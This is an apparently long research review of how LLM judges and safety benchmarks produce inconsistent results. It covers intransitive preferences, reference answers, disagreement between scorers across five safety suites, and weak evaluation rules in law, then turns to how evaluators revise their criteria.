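A judge may prefer output A to the reference, the reference to output B, and B to A. A ranking based on the reference then puts A above B, although the judge prefers B when it compares the two directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such intransitive preferences in AlpacaEval, using two judge models that are now old. In four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4 to 8 percent of prompts, most often when all three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the figure was 21 to 23 percent.

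The circles disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, but the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the models being compared, won 50 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent.

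Small mismatches like this can reorder models that are close together. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each one as the reference, and only 20 percent of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. The lists differed less than this suggests, because a model changes rank whenever it swaps places with a neighbour. On average, 61 percent of the models had the same rank in any two lists.

Part of the cause is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. Showing GPT-4 Turbo each pair in both orders and averaging the results produced 17 to 44 percent less intransitivity than choosing the order at random. Some circles remained even on prompts where the order didn't affect the judge's preferences. Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but made circles more common.

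### Choosing opponents

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. That puts four fewer of the 190 pairs in the wrong order, which may not justify the extra comparisons. They also describe a tournament in which each new model is compared with models of similar strength. Placing a model in a group of 20 then takes about five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings are almost as accurate.

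Don-Yehiya and colleagues would first ask whether the designer needs a complete ranking. Someone who has modified an existing model can compare it with the original. For three models, comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside reference. For a longer list, they suggest picking a middling model as the reference, checking its informativeness on a small sample, and publishing that figure with the results. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references.

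A middling reference model won't stay in the middle as newer models join the list. The designer will eventually have to replace it, and win rates against the new reference won't be comparable with the old ones. Comparing the same models against both references for a while would help show how much of any change in win rates comes from the switch.

### A reference system for safety grades

None of these experiments used safety prompts. But the best-known reference in safety grading, AILuminate's reference system, is used only to convert unsafe rates into grades, after the judge has labelled each response on its own. The conversion divides every system's rate by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged, so circular preferences and uninformative opponents can't distort the ranking.

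The reference does change what each grade means. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference system, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. MLCommons also describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety, given the state of the art. The reference combines two small open models (fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*). The minimum therefore depends on how safe such models are, and as they improve, a chatbot's grade can fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. That is reasonable for a buyer choosing among current products, but it makes grades from different versions of the suite hard to compare.

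Errors by the judge can also make a system look closer to the reference than it is. Ghosh and colleagues report that AILuminate's judge wrongly flags safe responses much more often than it misses unsafe ones. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 0.5 percent for the reference and 2 percent for a chatbot. With four times as many violations, the chatbot should get a "Poor". If the judge also flags 1 percent of safe responses, the measured rates will be about 1.5 and 3 percent. The chatbot then appears to have only about twice as many violations and gets a "Fair".

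The sample-size calculation does apply to suites that pass or fail each response. Suppose two chatbots respond unsafely to 2 and 3 percent of prompts, and never fail on the same prompt. Only 5 percent of prompts then separate them, and the worse chatbot fails on 60 percent of those. Detecting the difference takes 153 such prompts, or 3,060 prompts in total. A suite the size of StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, would provide about 16 that separate the two.

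### What a reference answer adds

With a reference answer, the judge can check a response against a solution it might not have found itself. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on 1,151 school and university questions. Five models graded answers that GPT-3.5 had written, and the researchers compared the models' average marks with human marks. They ran the test without a solution, with the correct one, and with a false one in which, for example, the main number was ten times too large.

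| Solution in the prompt | Average error (share of available marks) | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.772 |

Giving the judges a correct solution reduced their error by about a third, while giving them a false one more than doubled it. The judges often gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from the false solution, partly because the prompt told them to compare each answer with the solution and to mark strictly. The false solution distorted the marks much more than the ranking. Bad reference answers are therefore more dangerous in a suite with a fixed threshold than in one that only ranks models.

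Other judges make the opposite mistake and disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct names in reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by the altered references. Many relied on what they had learned in training, and the usual changes to the prompt did not fix this. The two results may differ because models learn a well-known name more firmly than the answer to a particular physics problem. If so, reference answers have the least influence where the judge's training is strongest, which would fit the finding that judges do not readily adopt new definitions of safety.

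Designers can get more from a good reference by telling the judge how to use it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that earlier prompts mostly just included the reference answer, which produced modest gains. Judges improved more when the prompt told them to choose the response closer to the reference in quality and content, while still checking that it addressed the request.

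### When a reference excuses a fault

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how a reference answer affects the grading of plans made by AI agents. Each of 3,808 tasks gives an agent a request and a list of 8 to 19 software tools, and the agent must plan which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. Five models wrote plans for easy, medium and hard versions of each request, the hard ones being the vaguest. Six judges graded every plan twice, once with the correct sequence of calls in the prompt and once without. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: the choice of tools, their inputs, their order, and whether the plan covered the whole request.

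A program also scored each plan against the correct sequence. The table shows how closely the judges matched the program, as a percentage averaged over the plans of four of the five models.

| Judge | Easy, no reference | Easy, with reference | Hard, no reference | Hard, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.9 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6 | 93.0 | 78.0 | 83.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.6 | 87.4 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
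| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 90.7 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 79.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.1 | 86.0 | 78.8 | 78.1 |

The reference helped five of the six judges on hard requests but only two on easy ones. Across all three difficulty levels, GPT-5.4 lost 1.5 points and Gemini lost 3.9. Most of Gemini's loss came from judging the order of calls, where its agreement with the program fell from 80.4 to 64.2 percent.

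Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The program calculates its score from the same correct sequence that the judges saw, so the judges could partly predict the score from the reference. When Verma and colleagues had a person check 120 hard plans, QwQ-32B lost its lead to GPT-OSS-120B.

The researchers looked for an explanation of Gemini's results and found 1,322 hard plans in which it apparently did not penalize a fault. In each one, the program had taken off marks for at least one criterion. Gemini gave a higher score than the program did when it graded with the reference, but not when it graded without one (allowing a margin of 0.1). If the search covered all 18,024 hard plans, these cases make up about 7 percent.

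In one case, a user's cloud computing bill has reached $4,800 in 15 days, and the user asks whether it will exceed an $8,000 budget with ten days left. The agent's plan begins with a tool that needs a predicted trend, which the request doesn't provide. Gemini marked the plan down for the missing input when judging without the reference, but with the reference it gave full marks for the order of the calls, on the grounds that the two tools were independent and could run in either order.

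This is the clearest of three published examples. In another, the agent left out the last of three calls, which would have estimated the shelf life of a cheese. Gemini gave full marks with the reference. Without it, Gemini gave half marks because of a repeated call, and never mentioned the missing one. The count of 1,322 also includes only changes in one direction. We can't tell from it how often the reference helped Gemini find a fault it had missed, or how many scores would have changed if Gemini had graded the same plan again.

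Verma and colleagues also gave two judges, Gemini and QwQ-32B, the correct sequence for a different task. Gemini agreed with the program about as well as when it had the right sequence. On hard requests, its agreement was 78.9 percent with either sequence and 84.6 percent with none. QwQ-32B's scores stayed almost the same as with no reference, so it seems to have ignored the irrelevant one. The researchers conclude that Gemini anchors to whatever reference it is given. But if Gemini had followed the wrong sequence, it should have failed most of the plans, and its agreement with the program would have fallen much further.

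A better explanation may be that having a reference changes how Gemini grades, whatever the reference contains. GPT-4.1 reacted similarly to an earlier score for a creative text. The prompts may also have contributed, since the prompt without a reference made full marks the default. That default suits easy requests, where most plans are correct.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

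Reference answers can also make a judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based grading of 624 answers to factual questions was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. On 26 correct answers that the references had missed, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that received relevant facts instead.

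Adding a fuller source doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave judges both an article and a reference text and asked them to find sentences the article did not support. The judges relied mainly on the reference, possibly because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one. They tended to flag correct sentences that the reference did not cover. The increase in wrongly flagged sentences was statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.047) but not under another (p = 0.133).

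Incomplete references are likely to be a bigger problem for safety suites, because a risky request can have several acceptable responses, such as a refusal, general information, or help with a harmless version of the task. If the reference is a refusal, a judge may fail a safe, helpful answer. If the reference is safe instructions, a judge may pass a response that follows the same outline but adds one dangerous step, much as Gemini accepted the plan with the missing input. None of these experiments tested for either error on safety prompts.

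A designer who uses reference answers could write one for each acceptable kind of response and tell the judge that matching any of them is enough but not required. The judge could grade a sample of responses with and without the references, as in *AgentJudgeBench*, and people could review the verdicts that change. The reviewers should count missed violations and false alarms separately, because these errors can cancel out in the unsafe rate.

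## How much the choice of prompts and scorer changes a safety result

A safety suite normally comes with both prompts and a scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recombined the prompts and scorers from five suites. In one set of chatbot answers, 97 percent were unsafe according to the scorer that came with the prompts, but about 12 percent were unsafe according to another suite's scorer. The choice of prompts also affects the results, though apparently somewhat less. For some kinds of harm, such as breaches of privacy, the suites hardly agree on which models are safer.

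### Five prompt sets and five scorers

The suites are HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, so someone comparing models might reasonably treat them as interchangeable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used each suite's scorer to grade the answers to all five sets of prompts. Five of the 25 combinations are the suites as released, and the other 20 are new.

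The tests covered 13 open models. Four are ordinary chat models, and three are "abliterated" versions, altered so that they rarely refuse. The other six were trained further, some for finance or medicine.

Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, but because the scorers shared answers, this variation can't explain why their grades differed. It could explain some of the difference between prompt sets, since each set required new answers.

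The table shows the average result for each scorer on its own suite's prompts and on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. The scale is 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), except for HEx-PHI's average grade on its own prompts, where it is 1 to 5.

| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Own prompts | ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any level of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |
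| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific, convincing answer | 0.211 | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises ethical concern | 0.568 | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | A grade of 4 or 5 for breaking the policy | 2.508 (grade) | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | about 0.12 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer uses a small, old judge model, prompted with graded examples, to detect whether the response contains an answer, so a harmless explanation can count as unsafe. This scorer also gave rates close to 1 on the other four prompt sets, so the prompts can't be the main cause of the high rates. Scores this close to the maximum are useless for comparing models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in R-Judge, a test of agent safety, where answering "unsafe" every time beat five of the models tested.

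Three of the scorers use the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, but their results on the ForbiddenQuestions answers range from 0.29 to 0.45. The differences in their instructions, rubrics, scales and thresholds therefore changed the result by about 16 points. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that a scorer's design affects results separately from its judge model.

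The prompts also changed the results. StrongREJECT's scorer gave 0.211 on its own prompts and more than twice that on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, while HarmEval's fell from 0.568 to 0.35. HarmEval's scorer was the more lenient of the two on the ForbiddenQuestions answers, although the results on their own prompts make it look much harsher, so no fixed adjustment could convert one suite's score into the other's.

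### Which choice matters more

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the two effects by measuring how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer, and then when they changed only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts.

They call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models. If either effect were equally likely to be larger, the scorer's would be larger for 8 or more of the 13 models 29 percent of the time. Their statistical test, which also accounts for the size of each difference, gives p = 0.05. The differences were largest for the abliterated models and those trained for a special field. The two effects were closer in size for the ordinary chat models, which are most like what companies release.

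The comparison also depends on which scorers it includes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of analyses that need to tell models apart, apparently including this one. For the average results on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.14 across the other four scorers and 0.32 across all five. Another sample of suites could easily produce a different ratio between the two effects.

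Some scorers gave steadier results than others when the prompts changed. The average standard deviation was 0.056 for JailbreakBench's scorer, 0.090 for HEx-PHI's, 0.139 for HarmEval's and 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the steadier results to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. A simpler explanation for JailbreakBench is that its scorer seldom labels anything unsafe, so its rates have little room to vary. When the scorers changed instead, the average standard deviation was 0.107 on StrongREJECT's prompts and 0.197 on HarmEval's.

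### How much of this comes from examples

The crossed design treats each scorer as a unit, so it can't separate the effect of the graded examples from that of the judge model, the rubric or the threshold. ForbiddenQuestions and JailbreakBench differ by 85 points on the same answers. That gap is an upper limit on the effect of the examples only if the other differences between the two scorers push the result in the same direction. If the ForbiddenQuestions instructions alone made the judge more lenient, for instance, its examples would have to account for more than 85 points. That seems unlikely for a scorer that looks for any answer at all, but the data can't rule it out.

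*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* gives a rough idea of how much the wording of a judge's instructions alone can change a safety result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests, using each of twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the prompt. Even among prompts with the same structure and style, the rate varied by as much as 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate, which was low with every prompt, varied by only 2.1 points.

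Most of this sensitivity came from copyright requests, whose rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less for every other category. A model that paraphrases a song may or may not have broken the rule, and a small change in the instructions seems to be enough to change the judge's verdict. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the 400, so they alone could shift the overall rate by about 10 points. The experiment had no human labels, so nobody knows which wording produced the most accurate verdicts.

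These shifts are about as large as the 20-to-30-point rise in acceptance that Ahmad and colleagues found when three of a judge's four examples were favourable. Examples and wording may therefore have effects of similar size, though Ahmad and colleagues used a much weaker judge on a different task. A direct test would take little work because Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13 sets of answers already exist. Someone could grade them again with the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, once with its examples and once without.

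### Which models change places

A uniformly strict scorer raises every model's unsafe rate but does not change their order. To see whether the order also changed, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models under each combination of prompts and scorer, again leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer.

The rankings of the safest and least safe models hardly changed. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Nearer the middle, WiroAI-Finance, a model trained for finance, moved by up to nine places, and another finance model and a medical one, Meditron3, each moved by up to six. The pattern was the same in the instructions experiment, where DeepSeek V3 was almost always the least safe and several of the models in between changed places.

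Some of this movement must be chance. If a model gives unsafe answers to 30 percent of JailbreakBench's 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.6 points, so two models with similar rates can easily swap ranks. But chance doesn't explain why specialised models moved most. One possible reason is that the suites cover these models' fields unevenly. For example, HEx-PHI, unlike StrongREJECT, has a category for tailored financial advice, so a model that gives such advice freely may do worse on HEx-PHI.

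Scorers can also make different mistakes on different models, as HarmBench's judge would if one chatbot tended to answer with stories. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems that are each unsafe half the time. The judge classifies 80 percent of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured unsafe rates are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if the judge catches 76 percent of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16 percent of its safe ones, but catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent for the second system. To detect the problem, a designer would have to report the two kinds of error separately for each model.

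### When the same category means different things

Khan and Hadfield-Menell next asked whether suites agree about particular kinds of harm. They used a test of construct validity that Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. If two suites both measure fraud, they should rank models similarly on their fraud prompts. These two rankings should also match each other more closely than either matches the rankings for other categories in its own suite. The test includes this second comparison because a shared scorer and prompt style can make unrelated categories look alike.

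The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A category passes the test if the first number is higher.

| Category | Same category, different suites | Different categories, same suite |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
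| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

A model's rank on one suite's fraud prompts is slightly closer to its rank on another suite's fraud prompts (0.842) than to its rank on the same suite's other prompts (0.813). For privacy, the order reverses and the gap is much larger. A model's rank on a suite's privacy prompts is better predicted by its rank on that suite's other prompts (0.685) than by its rank on another suite's privacy prompts (0.290).

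The difference between passing and narrowly failing means little here. With 13 models, a single rank correlation of 0.84 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.95. Averaging over several pairs of suites helps somewhat, but every pair uses the same 13 models, so the test can't reliably distinguish the fraud result from the malware result. The privacy gap is more than ten times the fraud gap and harder to dismiss. The choice of models probably also contributes to the high correlations within suites, because the abliterated models comply with almost anything and so fall near the unsafe end in every category.

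Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name and treated their analysis as exploratory, since two suites may use the same heading for different requests. A heading can also cover requests that aren't clearly harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that other researchers had written from companies' usage policies. One prompt asks how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they found only one where an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model could do badly in that category by answering ordinary questions about politics, and its result would differ from one on a suite that asked for disinformation.

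### The answers that divide scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most and found several recurring types. They don't report how common each type is.

Many prompts ask how something harmful works, such as how someone could use surveillance cameras or a data breach to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only explanations with steps a person could follow. Related prompts ask for reflection, such as how a person might react to learning that someone had secretly collected their travel history. Scorers differ on whether discussing the ethics of such a situation counts as unsafe.

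In another type of case, the user asks for ways that "I could" get personal details out of people by phone, and the model gives a vague answer. A scorer that weighs the user's stated intention may fail this answer, while one that checks for specific help may pass it.

The scorers also differ on refusals that include some background on the topic, which models often give when asked about race, politics or privacy. HarmEval's broad test of ethical concern can rate such a response "unsafe" because of the background alone. JailbreakBench's scorer would pass the same text unless it contained specific harmful details.

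Better judge models alone won't settle these cases, because the suites have different rules. Someone has to decide whether a refusal with an explanation is acceptable. Two labelled examples, one acceptable and one unacceptable, could then convey that decision if the judge follows them. Privacy appears in most of these types, which may be why it has the weakest agreement of any category.

### Wider evidence on agreement

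The five suites in the crossed study share a source for their categories, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares tests of quite different properties: bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Six leading models from February 2026 answered the questions both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a question among several calls to the model. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

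The choice of test explained 15.1 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 1.5 percent for the choice of model and 0.5 percent for the scaffold. Much of the 15.1 percent comes from some tests being harder than others. When answering directly, models avoided sycophancy 33.8 percent of the time but passed 90.8 percent of the bias questions. The interaction between model and test, unlike a difference in difficulty, changes which model looks safest, and it explained 1.9 percent of the variation, slightly more than the choice of model.

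Gringras summarises agreement with a generalizability coefficient, G, which estimates how far a ranking based on average scores would hold up under other tests and scaffolds. As *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains, the coefficient compares real differences between models with variation that can change their order:

G = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance that can reorder them)

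The result was 0.251, so the variation that can reorder models was about three times as large as the stable differences between them. But the calculation uses only five models and four tests, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite Gringras for "near-zero" agreement, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The current figure is too uncertain to support or refute that description. Low agreement would also be less worrying here than in the crossed study. A model can be unbiased and still flatter its users, so there is no obvious reason to expect tests of bias and sycophancy to rank models alike.

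That is mainly a reason not to combine such tests into a single safety score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives a stronger example, a pair of safety benchmarks on which models' results correlate at −0.56, so a model that does well on one tends to do badly on the other. Averaging the two would hide both results.

Gringras's evidence on scoring is closer to the crossed study. An early version of the work detected refusals by searching for keywords, and a later one used a judge model on the same responses. The two scorers had low agreement (a kappa of 0.35). Switching from keywords to the judge changed one apparent effect on DeepSeek's answers from −14.2 to +3.6 points and lowered the estimated rate at which information leaked between parts of a task from 39.3 to 4.4 percent. Four of five exploratory findings would have been wrong or overstated if they had relied on keywords.

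Results also changed with the form of the question. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did best when models chose from given options, scoring 57.1 percent to Claude Opus 4.6's 42.1 percent. When the models wrote their own answers, Opus led by 75.0 to 60.0 percent. The scorer changed too, because a program can read a chosen option but a judge model has to grade free text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the question form or the scorer reversed the order.

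Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the same pattern on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if a judge model scored both. Once the researchers controlled for this, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings. The study can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of free-text answers, because benchmarks with judge models also ask for them. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that aren't correlated.

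### Release decisions and the law

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model with an unsafe rate above 0.30, and its new model gets the average results on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. The company can release the model if it uses the scorer from HEx-PHI or JailbreakBench, but not if it uses one of the other three. If the promise doesn't name a scorer, the company can keep it by choosing either of those two, perhaps without intending to mislead.

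Laws can leave the same gap. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point to Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols. They find that NIST's risk framework, the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and California's SB 53 also rely on evaluation. In their view, these frameworks don't specify what counts as valid evidence, so developers can choose the prompts, the scorer, the threshold and how to report the results. Gringras notes that neither the AI Act nor NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks requires testing in both multiple-choice and free-text form.

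A rule would also have to specify how many attempts to allow per request. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a harmful request with a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One developer could report the share of attempts that succeed and another the share of requests that succeed at least once, and both could call the result an attack success rate.

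Regulators could respond by requiring every developer to use the same suite. Results would then be comparable, but any flaw in the scorer would become part of the law. Under the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, nearly every model would fail, including cautious ones that explain their refusals. Developers would also have a strong reason to train their models to do well on that scorer.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell want developers to publish the whole scoring configuration, including the judge's version, instructions, threshold and any examples, and to report whether the result holds under a reasonable change of scorer. They also recommend limiting each claim to what the evidence covers and periodically checking judges against current outputs. For illegal activity, malware and financial advice, they would require at least two suites. For privacy, a second suite might give a different answer, and people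 would have to review the disputed responses before anyone could claim a model was safe.

A developer can disclose every detail of a scorer and still have picked it because it gave the lowest rate. The crossed design could help to fix this weakness. If the law required developers to keep the outputs and share them confidentially with an auditor, the auditor could grade them with its own choice of scorer, at little cost and without access to the model. This would expose a result that depends on a lenient scorer, but not a convenient choice of prompts, because testing different requests requires new answers from the model.

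## How evaluators revise their standards, and why they often do not

People who grade model outputs often change their criteria within an hour, while a published safety suite may keep the same prompts and rubric for years. Researchers who interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks found that only one regularly updated his benchmark. A drawback of revising a suite is that nobody can compare its new scores with its old ones unless someone grades at least some of the same outputs under both standards.

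### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic tests for a language model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes each.

Most participants worked on a prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants edited. It also showed the participants outputs to mark as good or bad. It then generated several possible tests for each criterion and kept the test that best matched the participants' marks.

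Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

Grading also exposed disagreements that were not visible in the written criteria. Two participants had a rule against hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while the other wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which only checked for the symbol.

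One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. This is sensible if the marks have to be comparable, but EvalGen used these marks to choose its tests, so the tests reflected a standard the participant no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled in longer sessions, because the participants were adapting them to a particular model's behaviour, and a new model would behave differently. They compare the situation to a court, where new cases keep raising new questions. Their study had few participants and followed none of them over time, so it can't show whether this is right. It also doesn't show whether the revised criteria were better. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do.

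### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for a chatbot's answers in two stages. The participants first wrote criteria after seeing only the prompt, then read three answers and revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same.

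Some of the later criteria corrected real faults. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and "carb cycling" after reading an answer that recommended them. She presumably already had the relevant knowledge but had not thought to write it down.

Other criteria depended on what the answers happened to contain. The dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be before they read any answers, but they wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. The number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the second figure counts only new and revised criteria, so the dietitians had not necessarily abandoned their earlier ones. Experts, ordinary users and language models all added criteria about features that had appeared in the answers, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone.

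Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit the sample too closely to work well on other outputs. Their experiment can't answer this, because everyone in a field read the same answers. A researcher could give randomly chosen groups different answers to the same prompt. If the groups' criteria then differed in ways that matched the answers they had read, the sample would be influencing the standard. The experiment also didn't test whether the later criteria produced more reliable scores.

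Evaluators who fix their criteria in advance will miss faults that nobody foresaw, but if they revise the criteria while grading, the standard depends on which outputs they see first.

Suppose a grader judges 500 responses from each of two equally safe chatbots. Ten percent of each chatbot's responses break her original criteria, and another 5 percent encourage the user to borrow money to invest, a problem she hasn't anticipated. She notices it only after she has finished grading the first chatbot, and then adds a criterion for it. The first chatbot gets an unsafe rate of 10 percent and the second gets 15 percent. If she had graded them in the opposite order, the second would have looked safer. Mixing the responses would remove the advantage of being graded first, but both rates would still be too low until she regraded the earlier responses.

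She could instead develop the criteria on a separate sample, fix them, and then grade new responses. One of EvalGen's users suggested that everyone should look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria. A sample of 20 is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. A fault that occurs in 5 percent of responses will be missing from 36 percent of such samples (0.95²⁰), and one that occurs in 1 percent will be missing from 82 percent.

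Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria from the prompt alone and return later, if there is money for it, to look for errors and omissions in the outputs. This at least keeps a record of what the experts wanted before any model's outputs influenced them. A judge model's examples can be revised in a similar way. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes an earlier system, ALLURE, that compares a judge's verdicts with human labels and adds the cases where they differ most to the examples in the judge's prompt. The examples then cover the judge's known mistakes, but they also depend on which mistakes turned up first.

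### Why developers leave published suites alone

The developers of a published suite have more time to reconsider than someone grading tweets, but they may have less reason to. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks covering subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. One regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

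The developers gave mostly practical reasons for not updating their benchmarks. Updating takes time and money and brings little reward. One developer had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it, although he had put it online and presented it at a conference. Another, who worked on mental health, would have needed new data that was hard to obtain.

The developer who did make regular updates estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset he publishes. He assumes that AI companies will soon train on any public prompt, after which models will no longer fail on it. This is a reason to replace prompts, but not to reconsider what counts as harmful. When the interviewers asked specifically about changes in the meaning of harm, the developers agreed that such changes happen but were more concerned about leaked prompts and suites on which every model does well.

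Those who worked in industry said companies use a very different kind of test internally, one that draws on user logs, complaints and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. One developer called it an ecosystem that "constantly adapts". None of the five used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Companies hear about new problems from their users and have to decide how to respond, which gives them both material and a reason to revise their tests. But they rarely publish these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a change has made a test more accurate or just easier to pass.

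Five people from the researchers' own networks and social media are too few to estimate how many suites go without updates, but their reasons are plausible. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) suggests some commercial ones. A company has little incentive to give up a benchmark on which its model does well. A new version also interrupts public rankings and can undermine earlier claims, and the people who built the old one may want to protect their reputations.

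### Language that outgrows a test

Hate speech is a good subject for studying what happens to a suite that nobody updates, because its vocabulary changes quickly. The word "gammon", for instance, used to mean ham and became a political insult. *HALTT* (2026) notes that most published lists of hateful terms don't record how words change meaning.

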